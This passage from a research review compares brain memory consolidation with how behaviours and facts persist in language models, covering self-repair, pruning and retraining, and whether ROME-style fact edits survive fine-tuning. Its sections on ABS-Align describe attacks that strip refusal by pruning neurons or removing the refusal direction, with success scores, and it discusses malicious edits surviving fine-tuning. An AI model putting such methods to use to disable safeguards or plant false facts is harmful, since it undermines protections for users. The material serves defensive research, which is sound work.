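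Each connection also has two kinds of receptor, and its strength depends on their total number. One kind arrives immediately after learning but soon disappears. The other can last much longer, provided a switch on the connection stays on and activity keeps replenishing the receptors. These switches turn off at random, but more often in the hippocampus, so the hippocampal link fades while the cingulate link grows.

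In the model, recall replaces most of the long-lasting receptors in active connections with short-lived ones. The connections are as strong as before but will soon weaken unless further activity restores the long-lasting receptors. Recall also creates a new link through randomly chosen hippocampal units, and this link provides the needed activity. The memory therefore depends on the hippocampus again, but not on the original hippocampal units.

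The model reproduced all 13 findings that Helfer and Shultz set out to explain, with scores averaged over 100 runs. Removing the hippocampus soon after training impaired recall because the cingulate connections were still too weak, while removing it later did not. Removing it soon after an old memory was recalled impaired the memory again, this time because the connections were strong but unstable. Helfer and Shultz (2019), in *Neural-network models of memory consolidation and reconsolidation*, point out that earlier models could not reproduce this because they described each connection by its strength alone.

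Helfer and Shultz designed the model to fit these findings, so the match shows only that these mechanisms could produce the results, not that brains work this way. For instance, the hippocampal link fades faster after recall than after training because they built in a temporary increase in how often its switches turn off, and they say the biological cause is unknown. Other laboratories also failed to reproduce one of the 13 findings, the effect of protein blockers on very old memories.

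### How artificial networks differ

In the brain, the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly, which gives consolidation a direction, from the hippocampus to the cortex. Transformers have no separate fast store, and training usually updates all their layers together, so there is no reason to expect functions to move in one direction. In the Pythia runs, the leading head for agreement moved to an earlier layer in some cases and a later one in others. A prompt is a kind of fast store, since a model can use its contents immediately, but reading a prompt doesn't change the weights.

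Networks also have no default equivalent of the brain's replay of memories during sleep. A network practices a behavior only when its training data requires it. Most pretraining text requires grammar, so a model keeps practicing it, but a later fine-tuning dataset may contain no harmful requests, which leaves the model no practice at refusing them. Developers can add replay by mixing older examples into the new data.

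Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each unfrozen weight would affect the error, so it can strengthen any component that would help correct an error in the output. In Helfer and Shultz's model, by contrast, a connection strengthens only if both of its units are active. Artificial networks should therefore repair damage more readily than brains, provided that the damage causes errors on the training data.

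Finally, an ordinary weight is a single number and has no equivalent of the two kinds of receptor. A weight that carries an old behavior is no more protected than one that carries a new behavior, unless developers freeze it or penalize changes to it. Running a network also leaves its weights unchanged, whereas recall alone can make a synapse unstable.

The biology still suggests four predictions for networks, but they need adjusting for these differences.

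### Early interventions should last longer than late ones

Blocking the hippocampus impaired the later memory when done in the first two weeks, but not in the next two. By analogy, disabling the components that first carry a behavior should do lasting damage to that behavior only if done before other components take over. Removing an unwanted behavior soon after it appears would then have a longer-lasting effect.

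The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B is a good place to test the comparison with the brain. Head 7 of layer 15 was the most important head at step 2,000, but by step 50,000 it mattered little and head 7 of layer 13 had replaced it. Researchers could disable the layer 15 head for 3,000 steps, starting at step 2,000 in one run and at step 50,000 in another, then restore it and continue training. If the comparison holds, only the first run should end up worse at agreement. Disabling the layer 13 head should cause lasting damage at either time, as blocking the orbitofrontal cortex did.

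The difference would probably be small in this case, because training on nearly every sentence would push the model to rebuild agreement elsewhere. The prediction is more plausible when later training doesn't require the behavior. For example, if someone disables a model's refusal components and then fine-tunes it only on harmless questions, the training puts little pressure on the model to replace them.

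### New carriers should exist in weak form before taking over

Some evidence already suggests that a component contributes a little before it becomes important. In Pythia-1B, the layer-13 head that eventually accounted for most of agreement already had a small share while the layer-15 head still had the largest. But this is hard to distinguish from ordinary gradual learning. In the example of two heads that share a job, the second head also needed at least one nonzero weight before it could start to grow.

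A silent engram is a stronger case, because artificial stimulation can produce the whole behavior before natural inputs can. Refusal is the closest match in language models, since a refusal direction taken from an instruct model can also control refusal in its base model. However, the base model could already respond to this direction before safety training, whereas a silent engram forms as the animal learns.

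Researchers would have to identify successors in advance to test the prediction properly. They could amplify each head's output at an early checkpoint, list the heads that most improve the behavior, and check whether those heads later take over the behavior more often than other heads in the same layers. If they do, developers could monitor or protect a behavior's likely next location as well as its current one.

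Concina and colleagues' results suggest an exception for networks that already perform a related task. Such a network may use that task's components for a new behavior from the start, which would make the behavior less likely to move. This fits the finding that fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic strengthened a circuit it already had for tracking objects.

### Brief and prolonged removal should have different effects

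Mice could recall old memories when CA1 had already been silent for 30 minutes, but not when the silencing began with the test. A network with fixed weights has no equivalent delay. Other heads can compensate within a single forward pass, but this compensation doesn't build up across separate prompts. The useful comparison is between ablating a component at test time, which measures how much the current network depends on it, and keeping it ablated while training continues, which measures whether training can produce a replacement. Experiments that prune a network and retrain it do the latter.

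Restoring the component afterward would show whether the replacement lasts. In Goshen and colleagues' mice, prolonged silencing of CA1 did not impair recall, but silencing it only during a test the next day did, so the compensation was temporary. In a network, retraining changes the weights, so the replacement should remain when the original component is restored. Both would then support the behavior, and ablating either one alone might have little effect.

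The mice could compensate only for old memories, presumably because recent ones had no cortical site ready. If networks were similar, their components should compensate for one another better later in training. For bracket matching in Pythia-1B, however, the heads of layer 0 compensated for one another less at the end of training than earlier, so more training doesn't necessarily make a function more redundant.

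### Reactivating a behavior may reopen it to change

Using a behavior can't make it open to change again in a network with fixed weights. The closest equivalent to a reminder is further training on examples that call for the behavior, where a form of prediction error also matters. If a model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. Its size is only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, but 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5. Further training on a behavior that the model already produces with high probability should therefore change it very little, much as a short reminder leaves an old memory stable.

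Larger errors cause larger updates, but those updates may not change the mechanism behind the old behavior. In animals, a long mismatch between what is expected and what happens leads to extinction, which leaves the original memory in place. Fine-tuning can likewise leave an old capability in place beneath a thin wrapper. Researchers could vary how strongly new examples contradict a behavior, then remove the components that changed most and check whether the old behavior returns. If networks resemble animals, the old behavior should return more often after strong contradictions than after mild ones.

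The biology also suggests that reactivating a learned behavior might make it depend on an old site again. Researchers could test this by briefly training the final Pythia-1B model on difficult agreement sentences and measuring whether head 7 of layer 15 regains importance. They would need a second copy trained on ordinary text as a control, because components can regain importance without reactivation, as many neurons did during OpenCoder-1.5B's normal pretraining.

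The closest thing to a test so far gave a negative result. When one Pythia-410M run lost much of its ability to handle agreement and then relearned it, the new circuit contained almost none of the old neurons. A behavior can therefore return in a new location, so the fast return of unlearned knowledge doesn't by itself show which components now carry it.

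## What happens when components are removed and training continues?

A network can recover from losing a component because a backup takes over immediately or because further training rebuilds what is missing. To judge the effect of training, we first need to know how much the network can recover without further training.

### Compensation without training

Researchers call the immediate kind of recovery self-repair. In GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output in sentences like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much higher the model's logit is for the right name than for the wrong one. A logit is a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

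The intact model's margin was 2.57. Removing all three heads lowered it only to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, presumably because other components compensated when the backups were held fixed.

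Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the effect by comparing two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right word, leaving out anything later components do with that output. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the final logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

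If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models running on ordinary pretraining text. For many heads in later layers, the models partly made up for the loss, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored most of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair doesn't depend on training with missing parts.

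Some of the repair comes from components that normally oppose the answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of whichever word earlier heads are promoting. Without the name-movers, they have less to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to them. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that act in a similar way. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

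Rescaling also contributes. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling is not the main explanation for them.

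*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. The researchers varied the strength of an upstream signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and found that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose "own" is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5. The component normally contributes −0.3, and +0.2 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it seems to be compensating for the loss. Of the 81 neurons and other directions tested in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. These results come from a single task, judging statements true or false, though seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small followed the same rule.

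Self-repair also weakens the training signal for rebuilding a removed function. When other components already compensate for most of the removal's effect, as in GPT-2 small, little error remains for further training to correct.

### Pruning half a network and retraining it

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran an early direct test of such rebuilding. They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, for named entity recognition, which means marking words that name people, locations, organizations or other entities. They then looked for the neurons most closely tied to location names. Here, a neuron is an entry in a layer's output vector, not a unit inside an MLP.

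Lo and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of the difference between their average activation on location names and on other words. They divided the ranking into groups of 100 and defined a neuron's saliency as its group's place in the ranking, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. They then set the weights of the top half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the same task.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names it finds. A perfect score is 1.

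| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

These scores cover all types of name. For location names alone, DistilBERT's score in one run fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and was back at 0.941 after two epochs. The model had almost completely failed when tested right after pruning, so the weight updates must have restored the ability, rather than self-repair.

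It is much less clear that the pruning removed location names in particular. In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons lowered the score by 11%, while pruning the same number of random neurons halved it. So the ranking did not pick out the neurons this model needed most. Lo and colleagues take the faster recovery after targeted pruning as a sign that recovery is specific to concept neurons, but the model also had far less to recover. They ran the random control only on DistilGPT2, so removing any half of the neurons in DistilBERT might have been just as damaging.

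In both conditions, DistilGPT2 also performed better at the end than it had before pruning. The original fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, so the extra training alone may explain the improvement. A copy trained for eight more epochs without pruning would have shown how much improvement comes from extra training.

### Did location names move to earlier layers?

Lo and colleagues conclude that retraining moved the concept from later layers to earlier ones. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons with saliency above 0.5 fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%.

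However, the most salient neurons were still in the later layers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with people's names, the average saliency after retraining was 0.76 in layer 3, 0.80 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.87 in layer 6. At most, the concept had spread into the middle of the network.

Even the spread is uncertain, because saliency is a ranking and averages about 0.5 across all neurons whatever the model has learned. If the pruned half stays inactive, it ranks at the bottom, and the surviving half averages about 0.75. For the names of people, the averages in layers 5 and 6 rose from 0.56 and 0.61 to 0.80 and 0.87. Most of that increase would have appeared even if retraining had taught the surviving neurons nothing.

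The other two models don't clearly support the claim either. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of high-saliency neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. For DistilGPT2, the published figures conflict. The last layer's share falls from 25.8% before pruning to 7.8% after retraining in the results for targeted pruning, but rises from 7.0% to 28.3% in the results for random pruning. Both start from the same unpruned model, so the shares before pruning should nearly match. One set of results may have its columns reversed. If it is the set for targeted pruning, saliency moved toward the last layer.

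The pruned neurons may also have become active again during retraining. Lo and colleagues set the weights to zero once and don't describe any step that would have kept them there. A gradient still reaches a neuron's incoming weights as long as later layers use its output, so those weights can grow again.

Many of the neurons pruned from DistilGPT2 seem to have become active during retraining. By Lo and colleagues' count, the model has 5,376 neurons, with 768 in each of seven layers, including the embeddings as layer 0. Pruning left half of them, or 2,688. Hardly any neurons in layer 0 ranked in the top half by saliency before pruning or after retraining, so nearly all of them were kept. That leaves fewer than 2,000 unpruned neurons in the other layers, too few to fill the top half after retraining. At least 600 of the high-saliency neurons in the retrained model must therefore have been pruned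 earlier. Some of these may have carried values from earlier layers through the residual stream, without their own weights regrowing. In DistilBERT, the pruned neurons seem to have stayed inactive.

Lo and colleagues also asked why particular neurons take on the concept. For each neuron, they found the five words that activated it most before pruning and the five that did so after retraining. They averaged the word vectors in each set and took the cosine similarity of the two averages. Neurons that came to respond strongly to location names tended to score above 0.5, which suggests that they had already responded to related words before pruning. One neuron in DistilBERT at first responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight to a mixture of old and new words.

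Such neurons would be a little like the brain's silent engrams. But Lo and colleagues warn that similarity and saliency are only loosely related. For the names of people, average similarity was 0.04 in layer 6, where saliency was highest, and 0.93 in layer 0.

Neither saliency nor similarity shows whether the model uses a neuron. To find out whether the model now relies on different neurons for the concept, researchers would have to remove the neurons that became salient during retraining and see whether the model fails on location names again. Even if it did, that would show that the model had rebuilt the behavior in a new place, not that a working behavior had moved, because DistilBERT lost the ability before regaining it.

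### Training refusal into other neurons

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduces ABS-Align, a more recent method that tries to keep the behavior working while neurons are removed. It aims to make refusal harder to remove from models with public weights, where attackers can disable it by pruning a few percent of the neurons. ABS-Align gradually removes those neurons during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to refuse without them.

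It starts with an existing attack, TwinBreak, to find the neurons. TwinBreak compares pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and selects the 1% of MLP neurons in each layer whose activations differ most. It prunes those, searches again, and repeats this for five rounds. ABS-Align then proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze all the selected neurons, so that training can't change their weights.
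2. Prune the highest-ranked group.
3. Fine-tune the rest of the model, except the first and last layers, on pairs of answers, making the safe answer in each pair more likely and the unsafe one less likely.
4. Prune the next group at regular intervals, until all the selected neurons are gone.
5. Restore every pruned neuron with its original weights.

Freezing alone would leave the old neurons working, so training would put little pressure on the model to develop others. Pruning adds that pressure, and doing it in stages lets the model still refuse some requests while it learns.

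Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and another 1,000 examples to preserve general abilities. They then attacked the finished models in several ways. Two of the attacks, including NeuroStrike, prune the model, and a third removes the refusal direction from its activations. The researchers scored the responses to 313 harmful requests from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for detailed help.

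| Model | TwinBreak, before and after ABS-Align | NeuroStrike, before and after | Refusal direction removed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.75, 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74, 0.33 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.09 |

The TwinBreak scores are based on the most harmful response to each request across its five rounds. TwinBreak searched each finished model again, so it could also have found neurons that had only recently become involved in refusal. Letting it continue for 15 rounds, enough to prune about 15% of the neurons, raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

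These models are much larger than the ones Lo and colleagues used, and the experiment has better controls. On Gemma, the full method lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.23. The same fine-tuning without any pruning lowered it to 0.52, pruning random neurons on the same schedule lowered it to 0.50, and pruning all the selected neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38. So extra safety training accounts for some of the improvement, but removing the right neurons and removing them gradually also matter.

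This is good evidence that training can make refusal depend less on the neurons that originally carried it. It isn't evidence that refusal has left those neurons, because the finished model has them back. If the method works as intended, a second set of neurons now carries refusal alongside the first. A more direct test would prune exactly the original neurons from the finished model and check whether it still refuses. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not locate the second set, so the results don't show whether refusal spread to earlier or later layers.

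Stronger refusal in general could explain some of the robustness. The models also became harder to trick with prompts that disguise a harmful request, though the training data included no such prompts. Across ten kinds of disguise, average success rates fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. On 100 harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", the refusal rate rose only from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed the same or fell in the other models.

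The results also do not show that the new carriers would survive further training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, so a defense that withstands pruning could still fail when someone trains the model to comply.

### Movement or relearning from data?

Both experiments removed a behavior's components and then trained the models on that same behavior. Lo and colleagues' data labels 7,140 location names, and ABS-Align supplies safe answers to harmful requests. The models could therefore have learned the behavior from scratch in whatever components were available. DistilBERT's quick recovery doesn't rule this out, because the model had originally needed only three epochs to learn the task.

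Deeb and Roger designed a test for unlearning that could show whether knowledge that returns after pruning had survived or was relearned. They retrain a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then test it on others it can't guess from the first group. Suppose a model has learned the birthplaces of 200 invented people. Researchers prune the neurons that carry this knowledge, then retrain the model on 100 of the birthplaces. If the other 100 also return, the information must have survived the pruning, since the new data doesn't contain it. If only the retrained 100 return, the model has relearned them. Location names are less suitable for this test, because a model that sees some of them labeled can learn to recognize others from context.

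If the untrained facts came back, they could still depend on pruned neurons that had regrown. Researchers would need to hold the pruned weights at zero throughout retraining, then find the components the recovered facts depend on. If ablating these components removed the facts after retraining but had little effect on either the intact or the pruned model before retraining, that would be evidence that the facts had moved.

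Refusal needs a different control, because a model can generalize from a few refusals to many kinds of request. Researchers could use ABS-Align's 1,000 pairs to train a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. If it became as resistant to pruning as the hardened models, the new data alone could explain the result. If it remained much less resistant, the hardened models must have drawn on something they had already learned.

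## Do edits to located facts survive later fine-tuning?

It is hard to tell which components carry a behavior after pruning and retraining. Fact editing is easier to study because researchers choose which weights to write a new fact into, so they know exactly which ones changed. They can then fine-tune the model on something else and check whether it still gives the new answer. They know much less about where the model stored the original fact, but that matters little for making the edit.

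### How an edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME. It is a locate-then-edit method: researchers first search for the layers that seem to hold facts, then make a small change to the weights of one of them. The search, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

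1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

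$$\text{Effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 activation on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

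To change a fact, ROME treats the second weight matrix of one MLP, $W$, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the list of neuron activations on the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random lead-in texts. The value is the MLP's output. To make the model answer "Paris", ROME searches for an output $v_*$ that makes "Paris" likely but hardly affects how the model completes "Space Needle is a". It then replaces $W$ with

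$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the target output and the MLP's current output. The fraction controls how much of that difference is added to the output for each key. For $k_*$ it equals 1, so the output is exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys in Wikipedia text, and its inverse keeps the change small for those keys.

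Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The edit therefore has its full effect only while the earlier layers keep producing the same key for the Space Needle.

### The traced layer is a poor guide to where to edit

If causal tracing finds the weights that store a fact, an edit should work best at the layer it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already predicted correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how close the new answer's probability came to 100%.

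At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful on facts for which tracing had found a stronger effect at that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, though, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at that one layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other aims, including making the model less likely to state the fact. Across those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

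They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. A strong edit at one layer could then override what several others add to the residual stream. So a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the original fact was stored there, and if the best layer for editing changed after fine-tuning, that wouldn't show that the fact had moved.

The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt, without any training. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. However,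 the prompts were few and hand-picked, and the traces tended to point to the same general region.

Tracing one prompt to layer 12 before fine-tuning and a different prompt to layer 16 afterward is no evidence that a fact moved, because the change in wording could explain the difference. The repeat baseline here is how far the traced layer shifts between paraphrases at a single checkpoint. Du and colleagues used identical prompts at both checkpoints and found that post-training left facts at about the same depth. Their method removes this source of error, but the result may not apply to other wordings.

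### How many edits survive

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 native facts, which the model had learned in pretraining. They inserted false answers, such as Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and continued each edit until it succeeded. They then fine-tuned the models on other material, excluding texts that shared content words with the tested facts. A fact counted as kept if its answer was still the model's top choice, ignoring filler words such as "the".

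These are the results for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on instructions and answers:

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Native facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, layer 6 | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of layer 1 | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN, layers 27 to 32 | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN uses a separate network that learns to turn gradients into precise weight changes. Fine-tuning removed some of its edits but almost none of the native facts the model still got right after editing. The edits seem as durable as native facts here because the two groups started at different levels. All the edits worked before fine-tuning, but editing had already reduced the share of native facts the model got right to about 80%.

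Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, made up to 10,000 edits at once, then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions. One of their editing methods was MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and spreads the changes over several layers. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the new answers to questions from zsRE, a set of real-world facts:

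| Number of edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| 10,000 | 96.9% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 89.4% |

The unedited model scored 23%. Full fine-tuning seems to disturb edits less than LoRA does, but GPT-J also learned less from it. Without edits, the model averaged 37% on the commonsense tasks after full fine-tuning, compared with 64% after LoRA and 68% after DoRA. Fine-tuning is an unreliable way to remove a malicious edit, since most of these edits survived it.

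On CounterFact, the set of false statements that Wen and Zhang also used, GPT-J kept all 100 of its MEMIT edits after every kind of fine-tuning that Cheng and colleagues tested. But they count a CounterFact edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the original one, even if other answers are more likely than both. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered the probability of the new answer, "Apple", from 99.2% to 4.9%, below "Intel" and "Nokia". The original answer, "Microsoft", was less likely than "Apple", so the CounterFact measure would count this edit as a success.

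### Does freezing the edited layer protect the edit?

Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only some layers of GPT-2 XL in two experiments. In the first, they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five neighboring layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when the window was centered on layer 10, while native facts survived about equally well wherever the window was. In the second, they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived when fine-tuning started at a later layer, but they survived as well as native facts only when it was restricted to the layers after layer 40.

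Freezing the edited layer helps but isn't enough. The layer-1 edit was frozen in all four versions of the second experiment, but in three of them the model still lost more edits than native facts.

Cheng and colleagues compared fine-tuning only the edited layers with fine-tuning only the other layers. The GPT-J edits below come from MEMIT and the Llama2 edits from AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that should leave other facts unchanged. All fine-tuning used DoRA.

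| Layers open to fine-tuning | GPT-J, 100 zsRE edits | Llama2, 100 CounterFact edits | Llama2, 1,000 CounterFact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.1% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Edited layers only | 95.8% | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Other layers only | 86.4% | 72.0% | 60.3% |
| All layers | 89.9% | 61.0% | 56.9% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuning only the other layers damages edits more than tuning every layer. This is true of GPT-J, by 3.5 points. For Llama2, they appear to have mistakenly used GPT-2 XL's results for all-layer tuning in the comparison. The table uses the Llama2 results they report elsewhere, in which tuning every layer does the most damage.

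Both studies found that fine-tuning can disable an edit without changing the edited weights. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether the edited layers are especially sensitive comes from how they compared layers. Wen and Zhang compared windows of equal size, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared the six edited layers of GPT-J with the other 22, and the five edited layers of Llama2 with the other 27.

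Dividing the losses by the number of layers gives a rough correction. With 100 edits, Llama2 lost 6.8 points per edited layer and 1.0 per unedited layer, which fits Wen and Zhang's result. GPT-J doesn't fit it, because it lost between 0.5 and 0.6 points per layer in both cases.

GPT-J also learned less when fine-tuning updated only the edited layers. It then averaged 41% on the commonsense tasks, compared with 66% when fine-tuning updated only the other layers, so the edits may have survived partly because the model changed less. Wen and Zhang reduced this problem by training each model until it reached the same score. The studies also used different models, editing methods and training data, so we can't tell from them how sensitive edited layers are in general.

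### Neither study shows that an edit moved

When tuning the other layers makes an edit fail, the behavior disappears rather than relocating. The editing method wrote the change into five or six known layers, but the computation that supplies the key and uses the value is distributed across the network. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that the edited knowledge itself is distributed.

In Wen and Zhang's layer-1 experiment, fine-tuning changed nothing up to layer 10, so the edited MLP received the same input and produced the same output as before. Changes in later layers must have caused the additional losses. Those layers may have overridden the edited output or stopped responding to it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning could also change layers before the edit, so the subject may no longer have produced the right key.

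Researchers could test that last explanation by comparing the subject's key before and after fine-tuning. If the key is unchanged, they could double the size of the edit. If the new answer then returns, the later layers can still use the edited output, and something else was probably outweighing it.

Losing an edit usually doesn't bring back the original fact. For Windows Mobile, GPT-2 XL's top answer after two epochs of fine-tuning was "Intel", at 24.7%, and the original answer, "Microsoft", was not in the top three. Across their 50 facts, Wen and Zhang also found that the model tended to give another answer of the right type. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves the model guessing, rather than simply removing the edit and leaving the original fact intact.

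An edit can also seem to survive fine-tuning because the model guesses the right answer. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues inspected by hand, the edits that survived tended to have common answers such as "English" or "piano". One edit was meant to change the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to "English", but the edited model at first answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English", perhaps only because it had become better at giving a plausible language.

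Neither study directly tested whether fine-tuning moves an edited fact to other weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a ROME edit as the product of one column of numbers and one row, added to the original matrix. Researchers who saved this product could subtract it from the fine-tuned model. If the model still gave the new answer, and a copy fine-tuned the same way without the edit did not, other weights would have come to store the fact. This seems unlikely when the fine-tuning data never mentions the fact, because nothing in the training would then favor copying it elsewhere.

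### Why an inserted fact may be more fragile

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining spreads a fact over several layers, while an edit concentrates it in one or a few. If several layers each contribute to an answer, the others still contribute when fine-tuning damages one. This would explain why native facts survived equally well whichever window of layers was fine-tuned. Being spread over several layers would also make a native fact harder to locate, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' results.

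A native fact also appears in many different wordings during pretraining, whereas ROME optimizes its change for one prompt with varied text in front. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived fine-tuning on other facts in the same format better than other methods' edits did. They survived worst when the fine-tuning data was web text, film reviews or instructions. An edit may therefore depend on the model continuing to process sentences in that format the same way.

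A model's high confidence in an edited fact does little to protect the edit from later fine-tuning. After the edit, the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%, whereas the original model had given "Microsoft" only 25.8%. ROME can make an answer very likely without building the support that facts learned in the model's original training have.

The edited answer also seems to emerge earlier in the network than the original one. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany with an edit at layer 17, then converted the residual stream into word scores after each layer. "Germany" was the top word by layer 24, while in the unedited model "South" reached the top only at layer 42. If other edits behave like this, edited answers have to pass through many more layers without interference than unedited ones do. This could help explain why edits made with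 MALMEN, which changes layers near the end of the network, lasted longer. But MALMEN also computes its edits differently, so the depth may not be the reason.

Another possible reason Wen and Zhang's edits faded is that they were false. The model had already learned many associations between Windows and Microsoft, and fine-tuning may restore them even if the fine-tuning data mentions neither. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J also lost edits based on the real-world facts in zsRE. To separate the effect of the method from that of the content, researchers could teach the same invented facts to two copies of a model, one through ROME and one through varied texts mixed into continued pretraining. If only the ROME copy lost the facts after identical fine-tuning, the method would be responsible.

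## Does unlearning hold up under further training, and does better localization help?

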